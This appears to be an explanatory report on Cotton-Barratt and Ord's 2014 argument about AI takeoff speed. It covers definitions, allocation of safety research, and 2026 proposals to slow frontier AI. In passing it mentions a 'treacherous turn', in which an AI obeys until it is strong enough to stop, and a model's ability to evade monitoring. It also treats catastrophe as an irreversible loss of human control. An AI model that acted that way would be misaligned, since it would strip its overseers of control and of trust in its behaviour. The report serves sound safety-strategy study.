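# Cotton-Barratt and Ord on how AI takeoff speed changes safety priorities

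## What the 2014 note says and what "takeoff speed" means

In AI safety, "takeoff" means the period between the first AI with roughly human ability and AI that far exceeds people in almost all areas. Some people in the field expect this period to last decades, others weeks or days. In *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff*, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord (2014) asked how the safety community should respond to these different possibilities. They concluded that it should try to make a slow takeoff more likely, but focus most of its present technical research on preparing for a fast one.

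Cotton-Barratt and Ord published the note on 12 August 2014 on the website of the Future of Humanity Institute, where both then worked. The institute, an Oxford research centre for threats to humanity's long-term future, closed in 2024. Cotton-Barratt posted the note the next day on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do the most good they can with limited money and time. The note is about a thousand words long and contains no formulas or data. Cotton-Barratt trained as a mathematician. Ord is a philosopher, and was a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative when Rob Wiblin interviewed him for a podcast in July 2026.

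By 2014 people had argued for years about which speed was likelier. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, expected a single system to improve so quickly that the rest of the world could not control it. The economist Robin Hanson expected many projects to advance together. Brian Tomasik, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), expected a "soft takeoff" in which many sectors of society adjust to AI step by step. Nick Bostrom, who directed the Oxford institute, gave a chapter to the matter in *Superintelligence*, a book that came out in the same summer as the note. Bostrom's model is a single ratio:

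rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to turn that effort into improvement. Once the AI supplies most of the effort, optimization power rises with the system's intelligence. If it rises in proportion and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom thought, on these grounds, that takeoff would probably take years or less. Katja Grace summarised the chapter for a reading group that October in *Superintelligence 6*. She broke the argument into ten steps and did not think it held.

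Cotton-Barratt and Ord instead asked which speed would be more desirable and what that implies for action today. They thought people had discussed desirability less.

### Definitions of takeoff speed

Cotton-Barratt and Ord define takeoff loosely. It starts when an AI first comes near human level, and its end can be defined as either the point when an AI far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas or the point when AI systems do almost all economically productive work. A fast takeoff lasts months, weeks or days, and a slow one lasts years or decades.

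The two end points could be many years apart. An AI company might build a system that outperforms people at nearly everything and still need many years to put it to work, because factories, robots, laws and customers all take time to change. Such a takeoff might count as fast if measured to the first end point, after six months, but slow if measured to the second, after fifteen years. Cotton-Barratt and Ord do not discuss this case. Most of their argument concerns how long safety researchers have before AI surpasses them, so the first end point suits it better, and this report uses "takeoff" in that sense from here on.

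Bostrom also defined takeoff speed by elapsed time, but used three categories: fast (minutes to days), moderate (months to years), and slow (decades to centuries). His takeoff also ends at a higher level of capability, which he called strong superintelligence. Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), a catalogue of the competing meanings, quotes Bostrom's standard for this level as intelligence "vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". An AI could far exceed any one person in almost every area well before it met that standard, so the same takeoff can last longer by Bostrom's definition.

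In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition based on world economic output instead of AI capability, to distinguish an economy that accelerates in stages from one that jumps. A takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling within some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The same pattern should hold at other scales, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling, and so on. Even a "slow" takeoff is extremely fast by ordinary standards, since output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year a doubling takes about 23 years.

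AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looks through estimates of gross world product, reaching far back into prehistory, for times when output doubled in n years without ever having doubled in 4n years before. It finds two apparent cases. Output doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of agriculture, with no earlier recorded doubling in 24,000 years or less. It doubled again between 4000 and 3000 BC, with no earlier doubling in 4,000 years or less. The records for the first case are sparse. On these figures, a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would have no precedent in the last five thousand years.

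The labels match poorly. Suppose, for example, that the first human-level AI appears in January 2040 and AI far beyond human level follows 18 months later, in July 2041.

| Definition | What it measures | The 18-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord | Time from near-human AI to AI far beyond people | On the border: "months" makes it fast, "years" makes it slow |
| Bostrom | Time from human-level AI to strong superintelligence | Moderate, if that AI also meets his higher standard |
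| Christiano | Whether a four-year doubling of world output comes before a one-year doubling | Slow or fast, depending on the economy |

Christiano's definition depends on facts that the other two leave out. By his definition, the takeoff was slow if weaker AI systems had already spread widely enough to double world output between the start of 2036 and the start of 2040, and output first doubled within a single year in 2041. It was fast if the economy had grown at 3% a year until the new systems left the laboratory, and output then doubled during 2042. Barnett notes that output might never double in a single year. He calls this "no takeoff", and it could happen even if superintelligent machines arrive.

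Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, also compare Bostrom's definition with Christiano's and observe that the two can diverge if AI improves rapidly inside laboratories before companies deploy it. Other writers measure takeoff from a different starting point. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, measured from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. His starting point comes well before AI reaches human level in every area, so part of his takeoff is over before the takeoff described in the 2014 note begins.

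The mismatch with Bostrom's categories matters most for reading the note. His moderate category includes takeoffs of both five months and five years, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord class the first as fast and the second as slow. So a reader who accepts Bostrom's view that a slow takeoff is unlikely can't infer from it how likely a takeoff of three or eight years is, though the note would class either as slow.

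Clock time may also be the wrong unit. Barnett reports an objection to Bostrom's scheme, that one should measure takeoff against the work people need to do to make the systems safe, though this is harder to measure. The objection fits the 2014 argument well, because Cotton-Barratt and Ord care about how much useful safety work people can do during the takeoff, and months or years are a rough proxy for that. A two-year takeoff in which thousands of researchers can study the systems might allow more useful safety work than a four-year one that a single company keeps secret.

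### Takeoff speed and timelines

Takeoff speed is separate from timelines, which concern how long it will be until a given level of AI arrives. Human-level AI could arrive next year and take twenty years to pull far ahead of people, or arrive in 2070 and pull ahead in a week. "AI is moving fast" may refer to either timelines or takeoff speed, and evidence that human-level AI is near does not by itself show how long the next stage will last. Sarma and colleagues make this point about *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario with very short timelines, arguing that reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly human ability across a wide range of tasks) soon does not imply a discontinuous leap afterwards.

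Timelines and takeoff speed can still be correlated. The essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs a position that it associates with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. One premise of that position is that a slow takeoff is more likely if timelines are short. If so, delaying AGI might also make the takeoff faster, and someone who wants more time for safety work would have to weigh the years before human-level AI against the years after it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord do not discuss that trade-off. Their note concerns only what happens once AI is close to human level. They could draw on an essay that Ord had finished the month before for the value of work done long before that point.

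### Ord's essay on the timing of labour

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), Ord asked when an hour of work does the most good. An existential risk is a threat to humanity's survival or its long-term potential. Ord expected work on reducing such risks to continue for decades. His main reason for delaying work is what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to judge its form, its likelihood and the best way to address it.

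He imagines a woman who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer. She might later find that AI was not the most critical risk, or that she had picked the wrong part of the AI problem. Mainstream AI researchers might have done the same work anyway, or policy might have mattered more. In each case, her decade of work is worth less because of bad luck she could have avoided by waiting. So, other things being equal, an hour of work is worth more the later it is done.

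Ord names three kinds of work that gain from an early start. Course setting means checking whether the whole effort is heading the wrong way and redirecting it if so, which saves more effort the sooner it happens. Self-improvement means building lasting skills, influence or organisational efficiency, which people can use for longer if they build them early. Growth means using labour now to have more labour later. Money in a bank or the stock market might buy twice as much labour in two or three decades. Movement building, which means persuading others to give time or money to the cause, might do far better. Ord writes that an early hour could "very well" yield a hundred later ones, which is equivalent to growth of about 20% a year for 25 years. He allows for double-digit growth but expects it to flatten once the movement has reached the people who are easiest to persuade, so the hundred is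 best read as an optimistic case.

His remaining reason for starting early, serial depth, also applies to direct research. Serial depth means that some work must be done in order, as builders must put up the ninth floor of a skyscraper before the tenth. If safety research needs a long chain of results, each depending on the last, a thousand people working in the final year cannot replace a hundred people working for ten years. Ord was least certain of this factor. The business examples he knew of had lead times of a couple of years at most, which would not justify starting decades ahead.

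The balance he strikes depends on his timelines. He cites a survey of 174 experts by the institute, whose median respondent gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among a subgroup of leading AI researchers. That put most of the AI risk some 25 to 35 years away. He thought specific research done that early might plausibly have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while labour spent on growth or on finding a better direction might produce ten times as much. These are order-of-magnitude guesses, not results from a model. He advised favouring course setting, self-improvement and growth for the next decade and leaving most research on specific risks until afterwards. The exception was early research that helps those other aims, for instance by showing whether a risk is credible or by winning academic respect for the subject.

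In a paragraph added later to the version on the institute's site, Ord credits Cotton-Barratt with another reason for early research. Nobody knows when a risk will come, the labour devoted to it will probably grow each year, and each extra unit of labour achieves less than the one before. If the risk comes early, few people will have worked on it, so an extra unit of labour achieves more. Some early research therefore makes sense as a hedge, and Ord says the effect can be large. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) develops the idea at length.

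### The argument in outline

Cotton-Barratt and Ord apply both lines of thought about the date of a risk to the speed of a takeoff. They start from the claim that people would do much more safety work in a slow takeoff than in a fast one. Researchers could see what they were dealing with, so their work would no longer be nearsighted, and wider society would have time to take up the problem. A slow takeoff also seems to them more likely to leave many actors with advanced AI and none dominant, though they are unsure whether this is good overall.

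It follows that anyone who can influence takeoff speed should generally push for a slow takeoff, because the benefit of the extra safety work could easily outweigh whatever else we know about the two scenarios. But anyone doing safety research today should generally direct it at a fast takeoff, because so little other work will exist in that scenario that each addition counts for more.

To "condition on" a fast takeoff is to plan as though it were certain to happen. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think this may be reasonable for a researcher choosing a technical problem, since early work matters most in that scenario. They call it a mistake for someone choosing a strategy, because strategic choices can change the probability of a fast takeoff. Their example is neuromorphic AGI, a design modelled on the brain. Its workings would be hard to understand and control, so a planner who took a fast takeoff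 for granted would oppose it. But being hard to understand might also make it harder for the system to improve itself quickly. That would make a fast takeoff less likely, so they suggest that we should perhaps prefer this design.

In 2014, Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought the safety community had already absorbed the advice about research, but they were less sure it had given proper weight to the advice about strategy. They acknowledged that a better understanding of the scenarios could strengthen or outweigh either piece of advice.

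## Whether a slower takeoff is safer and worth pushing for

Cotton-Barratt and Ord give three reasons to expect a better outcome from a slow takeoff. Two are about the safety work people would do during it, and the third is about who would hold power.

The first is that researchers would no longer be nearsighted, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord think could make their work "several times more valuable". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar argument from experience with real systems in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels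 of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the value of a delay depends heavily on when it comes, and an extra year in 2014 would have helped little.

The next, and potentially much larger, reason is that in a slow takeoff people outside the field would see that the danger was close. Cotton-Barratt and Ord find it easy to imagine public support for safety work matching or exceeding support for work on climate change. This might produce hundreds of times as much work as researchers had done before. They expect this quantity to outweigh the limits set by work that must be done in sequence, and a slower takeoff also leaves more time for such work. If the amount of work grew 300-fold and each hour was worth three times as much, researchers would do the equivalent of 900 times all the earlier work. Even if returns diminish steeply, a fast takeoff would mean missing out on a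 lot.

Concern has clearly spread since 2014, though the evidence comes mostly from people who build AI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, lists a July 2026 call involving 1,134 staff at AI companies and a September speech in which OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the UN Security Council for shared safety standards. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) carried Amodei's appeal to a general audience on 12 September. None of this measures public opinion, and the 2014 prediction was about work, which is harder to produce than statements. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports one sign of work, which is that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to projects such as alignment. That is a real shift of labour,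 but far smaller than the world's effort on climate change.

The remaining reason is that a multipolar outcome, in which no single actor dominates, is more likely. A company that developed AGI commercially would probably license copies to others, and competitors would have time to catch up. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think a multipolar outcome would keep the balance of power closer to what it is now in the short term, which gives people more time to work on safety. They think it would also make the world less exposed to the failure of any one system, including a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop obeying.

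But they had good reason to be unsure about multipolar outcomes overall. Rivals may cut safety work to keep up with one another, or go to war, and each additional developer could make a disastrous mistake. A divided world does, however, let more groups influence the future, whereas a single winner could impose its values on everyone. Arms races also weaken the other two reasons. The extra years of a slow takeoff help only if people use them for safety, and competitors under pressure might use them to race instead.

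### Why strategy should not assume a fast takeoff

Suppose that a slow takeoff has probability p, and that the chance of a good outcome is S if takeoff is slow and F if it is fast. Then:

overall chance of a good outcome = p × S + (1 − p) × F

An action that raises p by a small amount d, and changes nothing else, improves the overall chance by d × (S − F). If, for illustration, S = 0.8 and F = 0.5, moving one percentage point of probability from fast to slow adds 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.3 percentage points. With p starting at 0.40, the overall chance rises from 62% to 62.3%. A planner who treats a fast takeoff as certain would see no value in the action, because they would put the chance at 50% both before and after it.

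The gain is small, but so are most gains from research. If the probability of a fast takeoff is 60%, a research project would have to raise the chance of success in that scenario by half a percentage point to do as much good.

The same arithmetic applies to the example of neuromorphic AGI, the brain-like design that might be hard both for people to control and for the AI itself to improve. Suppose this design lowers F from 0.5 to 0.4. It is still the better choice if it cuts the probability of a fast takeoff from 60% to below 45%. But a system that is hard to understand is probably harder to control in a slow takeoff too. If S drops from 0.8 to 0.75, the design has to cut the probability of a fast takeoff to below about 37%, which is a large reduction for one design choice to achieve. A brain-like AI might also have more human motives, which would count in its favour at either speed.

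The argument assumes that an AI must be easy to understand in order to improve quickly, which is doubtful. Today's large models are hard to understand because developers train them instead of writing their workings by hand. Yet Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation. A model can do this by writing training code and running experiments, without understanding its own internals. Opacity therefore looks less effective at slowing AI progress than it did in 2014.

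Ord now puts great weight on being able to read what an AI is thinking. Many current models write out their reasoning in words before they answer, and people or other AI systems can check this text for signs of trouble. In his interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord called this legible reasoning an extraordinary and unexpected advantage for safety. He thinks research that makes AI reasoning unreadable, while also making AI significantly more capable, could be among the most harmful ever conducted. He hopes moral norms can discourage it, as they have discouraged human cloning. This does not flatly contradict the 2014 suggestion, which favoured an opaque design only if it made a fast takeoff less likely. The research Ord fears would make AI more capable as well as opaque, so it would not meet that condition.

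The note's other example is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each gain helps produce the next. Safety researchers studied it because it could cause a fast takeoff. Cotton-Barratt and Ord approved of this, but warned that describing how powerful the method might be could encourage somebody to use it. On the numbers above, a warning that leads to better research and raises F by one percentage point adds 0.6 points to the overall chance of a good outcome. If the warning also makes a fast takeoff two points more likely, that cancels the gain. The worry about encouraging developers was reasonable when few of them had the idea in mind. Amodei reports that recursive self-improvement is now starting across the industry, so developers would probably learn little from another public warning.

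### Ways a slow takeoff could be worse

A slow takeoff might make people complacent. If AI grows a little more capable each year and no catastrophe follows, warnings will start to sound alarmist. Developers may scrutinize each small step less than they would one large step, and a society that depends on AI will be reluctant to give it up. Early work on laws and institutions may also lose its value, because AI could change those institutions before the critical moment. Small steps do make it easier for engineers to notice a fault and for governments to step in. Whether they do so depends on how competent they are, and the record with other technologies is mixed.

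Sarma (2017) argues in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that a "hard" takeoff, lasting minutes, hours or days, could disrupt the world less than a gradual one. Takeoff speed is how fast the AI's intelligence grows, not how fast the world changes. An AI far more intelligent than any person would act with more information and skill, so it could introduce changes more carefully than a less capable one. This holds only if its designers have given it the right values and those values remain stable. Cotton-Barratt and Ord want a slow takeoff largely because it gives people more time to achieve that. Sarma's argument is therefore a reason to move quickly after solving that problem, but gives little reason to do so before then.

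A stronger objection is that attempts to slow AI down can backfire, because computer chips accumulate in the meantime. Suppose governments ban the largest training runs for three years while the world's stock of suitable chips doubles annually. When the ban ends, a developer can use eight times as many chips as before, and AI may quickly pass through levels of capability it would otherwise have passed through gradually. People in the field call this surplus of computing power a compute overhang.

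OpenAI once used this argument in favour of moving early. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* quotes a 2023 statement in which Altman wrote that many at the company thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff. Part of the reasoning was that there would be less surplus computing power if AGI came soon. The essay adds that coordination was easier while only a handful of companies, all Western, led the field. On this view, a leading company might do well to use new chips as they arrive, which would leave less time before the takeoff but more time during it.

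Readers of the essay objected that a company can speed up AGI more easily than it can make the takeoff gradual. If takeoff speed depends mainly on the technology, the company loses time now and may not get a slower takeoff in return. Another commenter guessed that a pause would gain six months now and lose three months later. At that rate, a pause is worthwhile unless a later month is worth more than twice as much as an earlier one. A third commenter guessed that later months are ten times as valuable for alignment research, in which case the pause would not be worthwhile.

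A more direct remedy is to restrict the chips. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord suggests that governments worried about chips accumulating could extend restrictions to the few companies that make crucial chipmaking equipment. This would be a much larger intervention than a ban on training runs, but it would stop the surplus from building up.

### Slowing down as policy

By late 2026 the largest AI companies were proposing ways to slow themselves down. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin reports that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a company would have to show adequate safeguards before it passed each one. OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. It did not say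 where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It wanted shared rules so that cautious companies would not fall behind, and said its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but objected to basing a limit on perplexity. Perplexity reflects only the first stage of training, when a model learns from a mass of text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage when the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, which can make a large difference. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan compared two OpenAI models that predict text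 almost equally well but differ on Anthropic's index of general capability, where GPT-4o scores 127 and o3 scores 149. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than either but scores 137, so a cap on text prediction would have stopped it before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also thinks companies could game the measure. They could adjust training so that the score looks worse while the model stays just as strong, as the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains. A limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. He would also track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

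Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites another of Anthropic's points, that companies held back by a limit could use the time to find better ways to train models. This is the chip objection applied to ideas instead of hardware. It is harder to answer because inspectors can count chips but can't easily stop a researcher from thinking of a better algorithm.

Anthropic has also taken some steps alone. Rojas reports that it delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve future ones. Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) says that Anthropic also wants a legal restriction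 of 60 to 90 days on AI self-improvement.

Six weeks is short compared with the years that separate a slow takeoff from a fast one. The waiting period could matter more, because it slows the feedback that might make a takeoff fast. Suppose a takeoff runs through six generations of models, each helping to build the next. A 14-day wait after each generation adds 12 weeks, while a 90-day wait adds about 18 months. The real delay would be shorter, since older models could continue the research during each wait.

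Ord told Wiblin that he prefers a moratorium on superintelligence to a pause. Development resumes by default after a pause, whereas a moratorium stays in force until society decides there is a compelling case for lifting it. He thinks humanity hasn't established that superintelligence would be safe or that anyone has the legitimacy to create it. A moratorium that took hold after AI reached human level would also produce a slow takeoff in the 2014 sense, by stopping the process partway.

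Ord accepts that a long moratorium might provoke a backlash, let computing power accumulate, or leave many developers just below the threshold, ready to race when the moratorium ends. But he thinks it could also become normal, discourage speculative investment and grow easier to maintain. He expects the United States and China to take an agreement more seriously if gradual progress makes the danger visible, so on his account slow early progress helps to slow later progress. The main obstacle is verification. Ord notes that during the Cold War the superpowers cut nuclear bombers in half on the runway so that the other side's spy planes could see the wreckage. Rival countries might similarly destroy matching quantities of chips.

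### A model of how much delay helps

Delay makes AI safer only if people learn enough in the meantime. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds this condition into a mathematical model of takeoff. The takeoff starts with AI that can automate all software engineering and ends with AI that dominates top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. In the model, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control. The chance drops to about 40% under a "safety-case regime", in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it.

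Gan took these three figures from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI, and fitted the model to them, so the model's results are not evidence that they are right. Gan also cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the danger much lower, at 5 to 10%.

Gan separates two kinds of danger. State hazard comes from having a powerful model in the world, and grows with every month that people operate it. Step hazard comes from building a stronger model with unknown properties, and depends on how far capability advances, not how long that takes. Slowing down therefore adds to the state hazard and leaves the step hazard unchanged. Safety research reduces both, which can make delay worthwhile. To get from 75% to 40%, Gan treats the safety-case regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, and calculates that each month of ordinary safety research would have to remove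 8.3% of all later danger, though nobody has measured how much it actually removes.

The timing of a pause matters if the research turns out to be useless. On Gan's numbers, a wasted year at the start, when the models are still fairly weak, would raise the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 76%, while a wasted month at the end would raise it to about 86%. An early pause therefore risks little in this model, but only because the model assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

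Gan also examines a plan in which a company spends a year on safety research alone and then follows its original development schedule a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the company can keep to the schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as the fitted figure, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If the research is less than 57% as productive, no plan can keep the monthly danger under Gan's cap without a delay of more than a year.

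In this plan, the chips that accumulate during the delay make the takeoff safer, contrary to the overhang objection. The conclusions differ because Gan assumes the company will keep to the old schedule after the year is over, while the objection depends on the company using every chip it has to go faster.

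## Why today's research might still prepare for a fast takeoff

Cotton-Barratt and Ord advise researchers today to prepare for a fast takeoff because few other people would have time to help if one happened. They describe this as a hedge, so a researcher can follow the advice without wanting or expecting a fast takeoff.

The argument depends on diminishing returns. If the thousandth researcher achieved as much as the tenth, the value of one researcher's work would be the same however many others joined. In separate work on problems of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt gives reasons to expect diminishing returns and estimates how steep they are.

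### Problems of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt considers problems that people need to solve only once and whose difficulty they can't estimate even to within a factor of ten. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor and writing down a concrete description of human values. In his model, a problem stays entirely unsolved until researchers have put in D units of work, and then it is completely solved. His rough test for this much uncertainty is that no tenfold range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 units, has more than a 30% chance of containing D.

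He then approximates by treating every doubling of difficulty as equally likely, between a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest plausible difficulty y. The chance that z units of work will be enough is:

chance of success = ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

This gives logarithmic returns, meaning each doubling of total work adds the same amount to the chance of success. Suppose that making advanced AI safe takes between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years. Each doubling then adds about 7.5 percentage points. A total of 1,000 researcher-years gives a 25% chance of success, and 100,000 gives 75%.

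The value of one extra unit is 1 ÷ (z × ln(y/x)), so it is inversely proportional to the total, z. An extra researcher-year matters only if D lies just above what everyone else will supply, which becomes less likely as that supply grows. In the example, an extra researcher-year raises the chance of success by about 0.011 percentage points when the total is 1,000 researcher-years, and by a hundredth as much when the total is 100,000.

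If those are the totals for a fast and a slow takeoff, both pieces of advice in the 2014 note follow from the same curve. Success would then be three times as likely in the slow takeoff, but each extra year of research would do a hundred times as much good in the fast one.

Cotton-Barratt stresses that returns are never exactly logarithmic. He also starts from a different assumption, a power-law distribution of difficulty, and again finds that the value of an extra unit of work is inversely proportional to the work already done. But he gives cases where the approximation fails. If a project needs 1,000 units of routine work on top of a part of unknown difficulty, 900 units can't complete it. Safety research may be like this if every workable method needs a long programme of testing. A fast takeoff might not leave enough time for that testing, in which case an extra unit of work would achieve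 nothing.

### Comparing a fast and a slow takeoff

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt turns this into a way of comparing scenarios. The value of one more unit of work on a scenario is proportional to:

p × n ÷ r

Here p is the probability of the scenario, n is how relevant present work will be to it, and r is the total work it will receive by the time people need a solution, with irrelevant work given less weight. He wrote the formula to compare AI that comes soon with AI that comes later. Applying it to takeoff speed is a natural extension.

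Suppose that present work is equally relevant to both speeds, and that a fast takeoff has a probability of 10%. If a slow takeoff would receive 100 times as much work as a fast one, preparing for a fast takeoff is about 11 times as valuable as preparing for a slow one, since (0.1 ÷ 0.9) × 100 ≈ 11. If a slow takeoff would receive only five times as much, preparing for a fast one is about 0.56 times as valuable, so preparing for a slow one is better.

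| Work in a slow takeoff, relative to a fast one | Value of extra work on fast relative to slow, if fast has a 10% chance | Probability of fast takeoff at which the values are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 0.56 | 17% |
| 100 times | 11 | 1% |
| 300 times | 33 | 0.3% |

Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested that a slow takeoff would bring hundreds of times as much work as a fast one. If so, preparing for a fast takeoff could be a researcher's best choice even if they think it very unlikely.

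The answer could change if today's research is more useful in one kind of takeoff than the other. If a fast takeoff came from an unfamiliar kind of AI, today's research might be only a tenth as useful there as in a slow takeoff that grew out of existing systems. That would shrink the 11 to 1 advantage to about 1.1 to 1. But today's research could instead be less useful in a slow takeoff, because the technology would have more years to change.

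The relative gap in total work is also likely to shrink as the safety field grows, because general research done before AI reaches human level counts towards the total at either speed. Suppose researchers have done 100 units by then, and a slow takeoff would add 30,000. A slow takeoff then receives about 300 times as much work as a fast one. If a larger field had done 2,000 units by then, and a slow takeoff still added 30,000, the ratio would fall to 16. The break-even probability would rise from about 0.3% to about 6%. A larger field might also do more work during a slow takeoff, which would offset some of this change. Still, the advice was probably better in 2014, when very few people worked on AI safety, than it is today.

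The formula also gives only the value of one more unit of research, which isn't enough to determine how the whole field should divide its work. As researchers move to the fast scenario, further work there becomes less valuable because more has already been done. Suppose the field has 1,000 units to divide between research useful only in a fast takeoff and research useful only in a slow one, with probabilities of 10% and 90%. If others will add 2,000 units during a slow takeoff, the best split is 300 units for fast and 700 for slow. If others will add 30,000, all 1,000 should go to fast.

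### Estimates for early and late AI

In the 2015 report, Cotton-Barratt puts numbers into the formula for timelines, comparing scenarios in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years with those in which it arrives in 20 to 70 years. He collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, eight for the relative probability and five for each of the other quantities.

| Quantity | Median | Range |
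|---|---|---|
| Probability of early AI relative to late AI | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of present work to early AI relative to late AI | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work late AI will receive relative to early AI | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Work already done on late AI relative to early AI | 3 | 1 to 10 |

Multiplying the medians for the direct value of research gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on early AI is about three times as valuable, even though the researchers thought early AI was much less likely.

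This calculation assumes that present work doesn't affect how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite extreme, in which work attracts more work and the total grows exponentially. If somebody raises the total by 1% today, it will still be 1% higher when AI arrives, whenever that is. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase is worth the same at any date, so the comparison depends on how much work people have already done rather than on late AI's larger future workforce. Adding 1% is easier when the total is small. The medians then give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on late AI about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early AI.

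He thinks the truth lies between the two models. He concludes that neither scenario beats the other by several orders of magnitude, and that the results weakly support putting more effort into early AI. He also warns that replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse the answer. Multiplying the lowest figures in each range gives 0.12 for direct work, and multiplying the highest gives 153. Any one person may not have given all the lowest or all the highest figures, but the median of 3.3 is still weak evidence because the estimates are so few and vary so widely.

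The growth model weakens the case for preparing for a fast takeoff more than the case for preparing for early AI. With a 10% chance of a fast takeoff and equal past work on each scenario, it gives a ratio of 0.11, or 9 to 1 in favour of preparing for a slow takeoff. The direct model, with 100 times as much work in a slow takeoff, gave 11 to 1 in favour of preparing for a fast one. So a researcher who solves a technical problem and one who recruits or trains other researchers could reasonably prepare for different speeds.

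Cotton-Barratt gave a psychological reason to expect too little work on early scenarios. If AI has a 1% chance of coming soon, in most of the remaining cases that chance will look like zero in hindsight. It is hard to ask somebody to spend twenty years on work that will probably look wasted. But people also like problems that are close and concrete, which could draw too many of them to early scenarios. He thought the fear of looking silly was probably stronger. He also saw some danger that a large effort aimed at early AI would seem overconfident, and would make it harder to win attention for later AI if AI didn't arrive by the early date.

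### Is a fast takeoff too hopeless or too unlikely?

In February 2017 a reader of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's note asked whether the argument depends on how optimistic one is about each scenario. The reader imagined an S-shaped curve, on which the first units of work achieve almost nothing, the middle ones a lot and the last ones little. If a fast takeoff leaves so little time that success is nearly hopeless, work on that scenario falls on the flat part at the bottom of the curve. Extra work might then do more good in a slow takeoff, where the curve is steep.

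A reply the same day accepted that this calls for an adjustment, but only a modest one. According to the reply, no argument about the problem's difficulty was very robust, so people should take a wide range of difficulties seriously. An S-shaped curve is plausible if the horizontal axis shows doublings of work, but each step along that axis takes twice as much work as the one before. Suppose that doubling the work adds two percentage points in a fast takeoff, where the total is 1,000 researcher-years, and ten points in a slow one, where the total is 100,000. The slow takeoff is on the steeper part of the curve, but doubling its total takes 100 times as much work, so each added researcher-year still achieves about 20 times more in the fast takeoff.

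The reply is convincing for somebody who is unsure how hard the problem is, but not for somebody with good reason to think a fast takeoff almost certainly fatal. If a doubling added only 0.05 points in the fast takeoff, an extra researcher-year would achieve half as much there as in the slow one. The problem might also be impossible to solve in the time available. In the discussion under *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt recommends multiplying the value of the work by the chance that a solution is possible. If that chance is 20% for a fast takeoff and 100% for a slow one, an 11 to 1 advantage drops to about 2 to 1.

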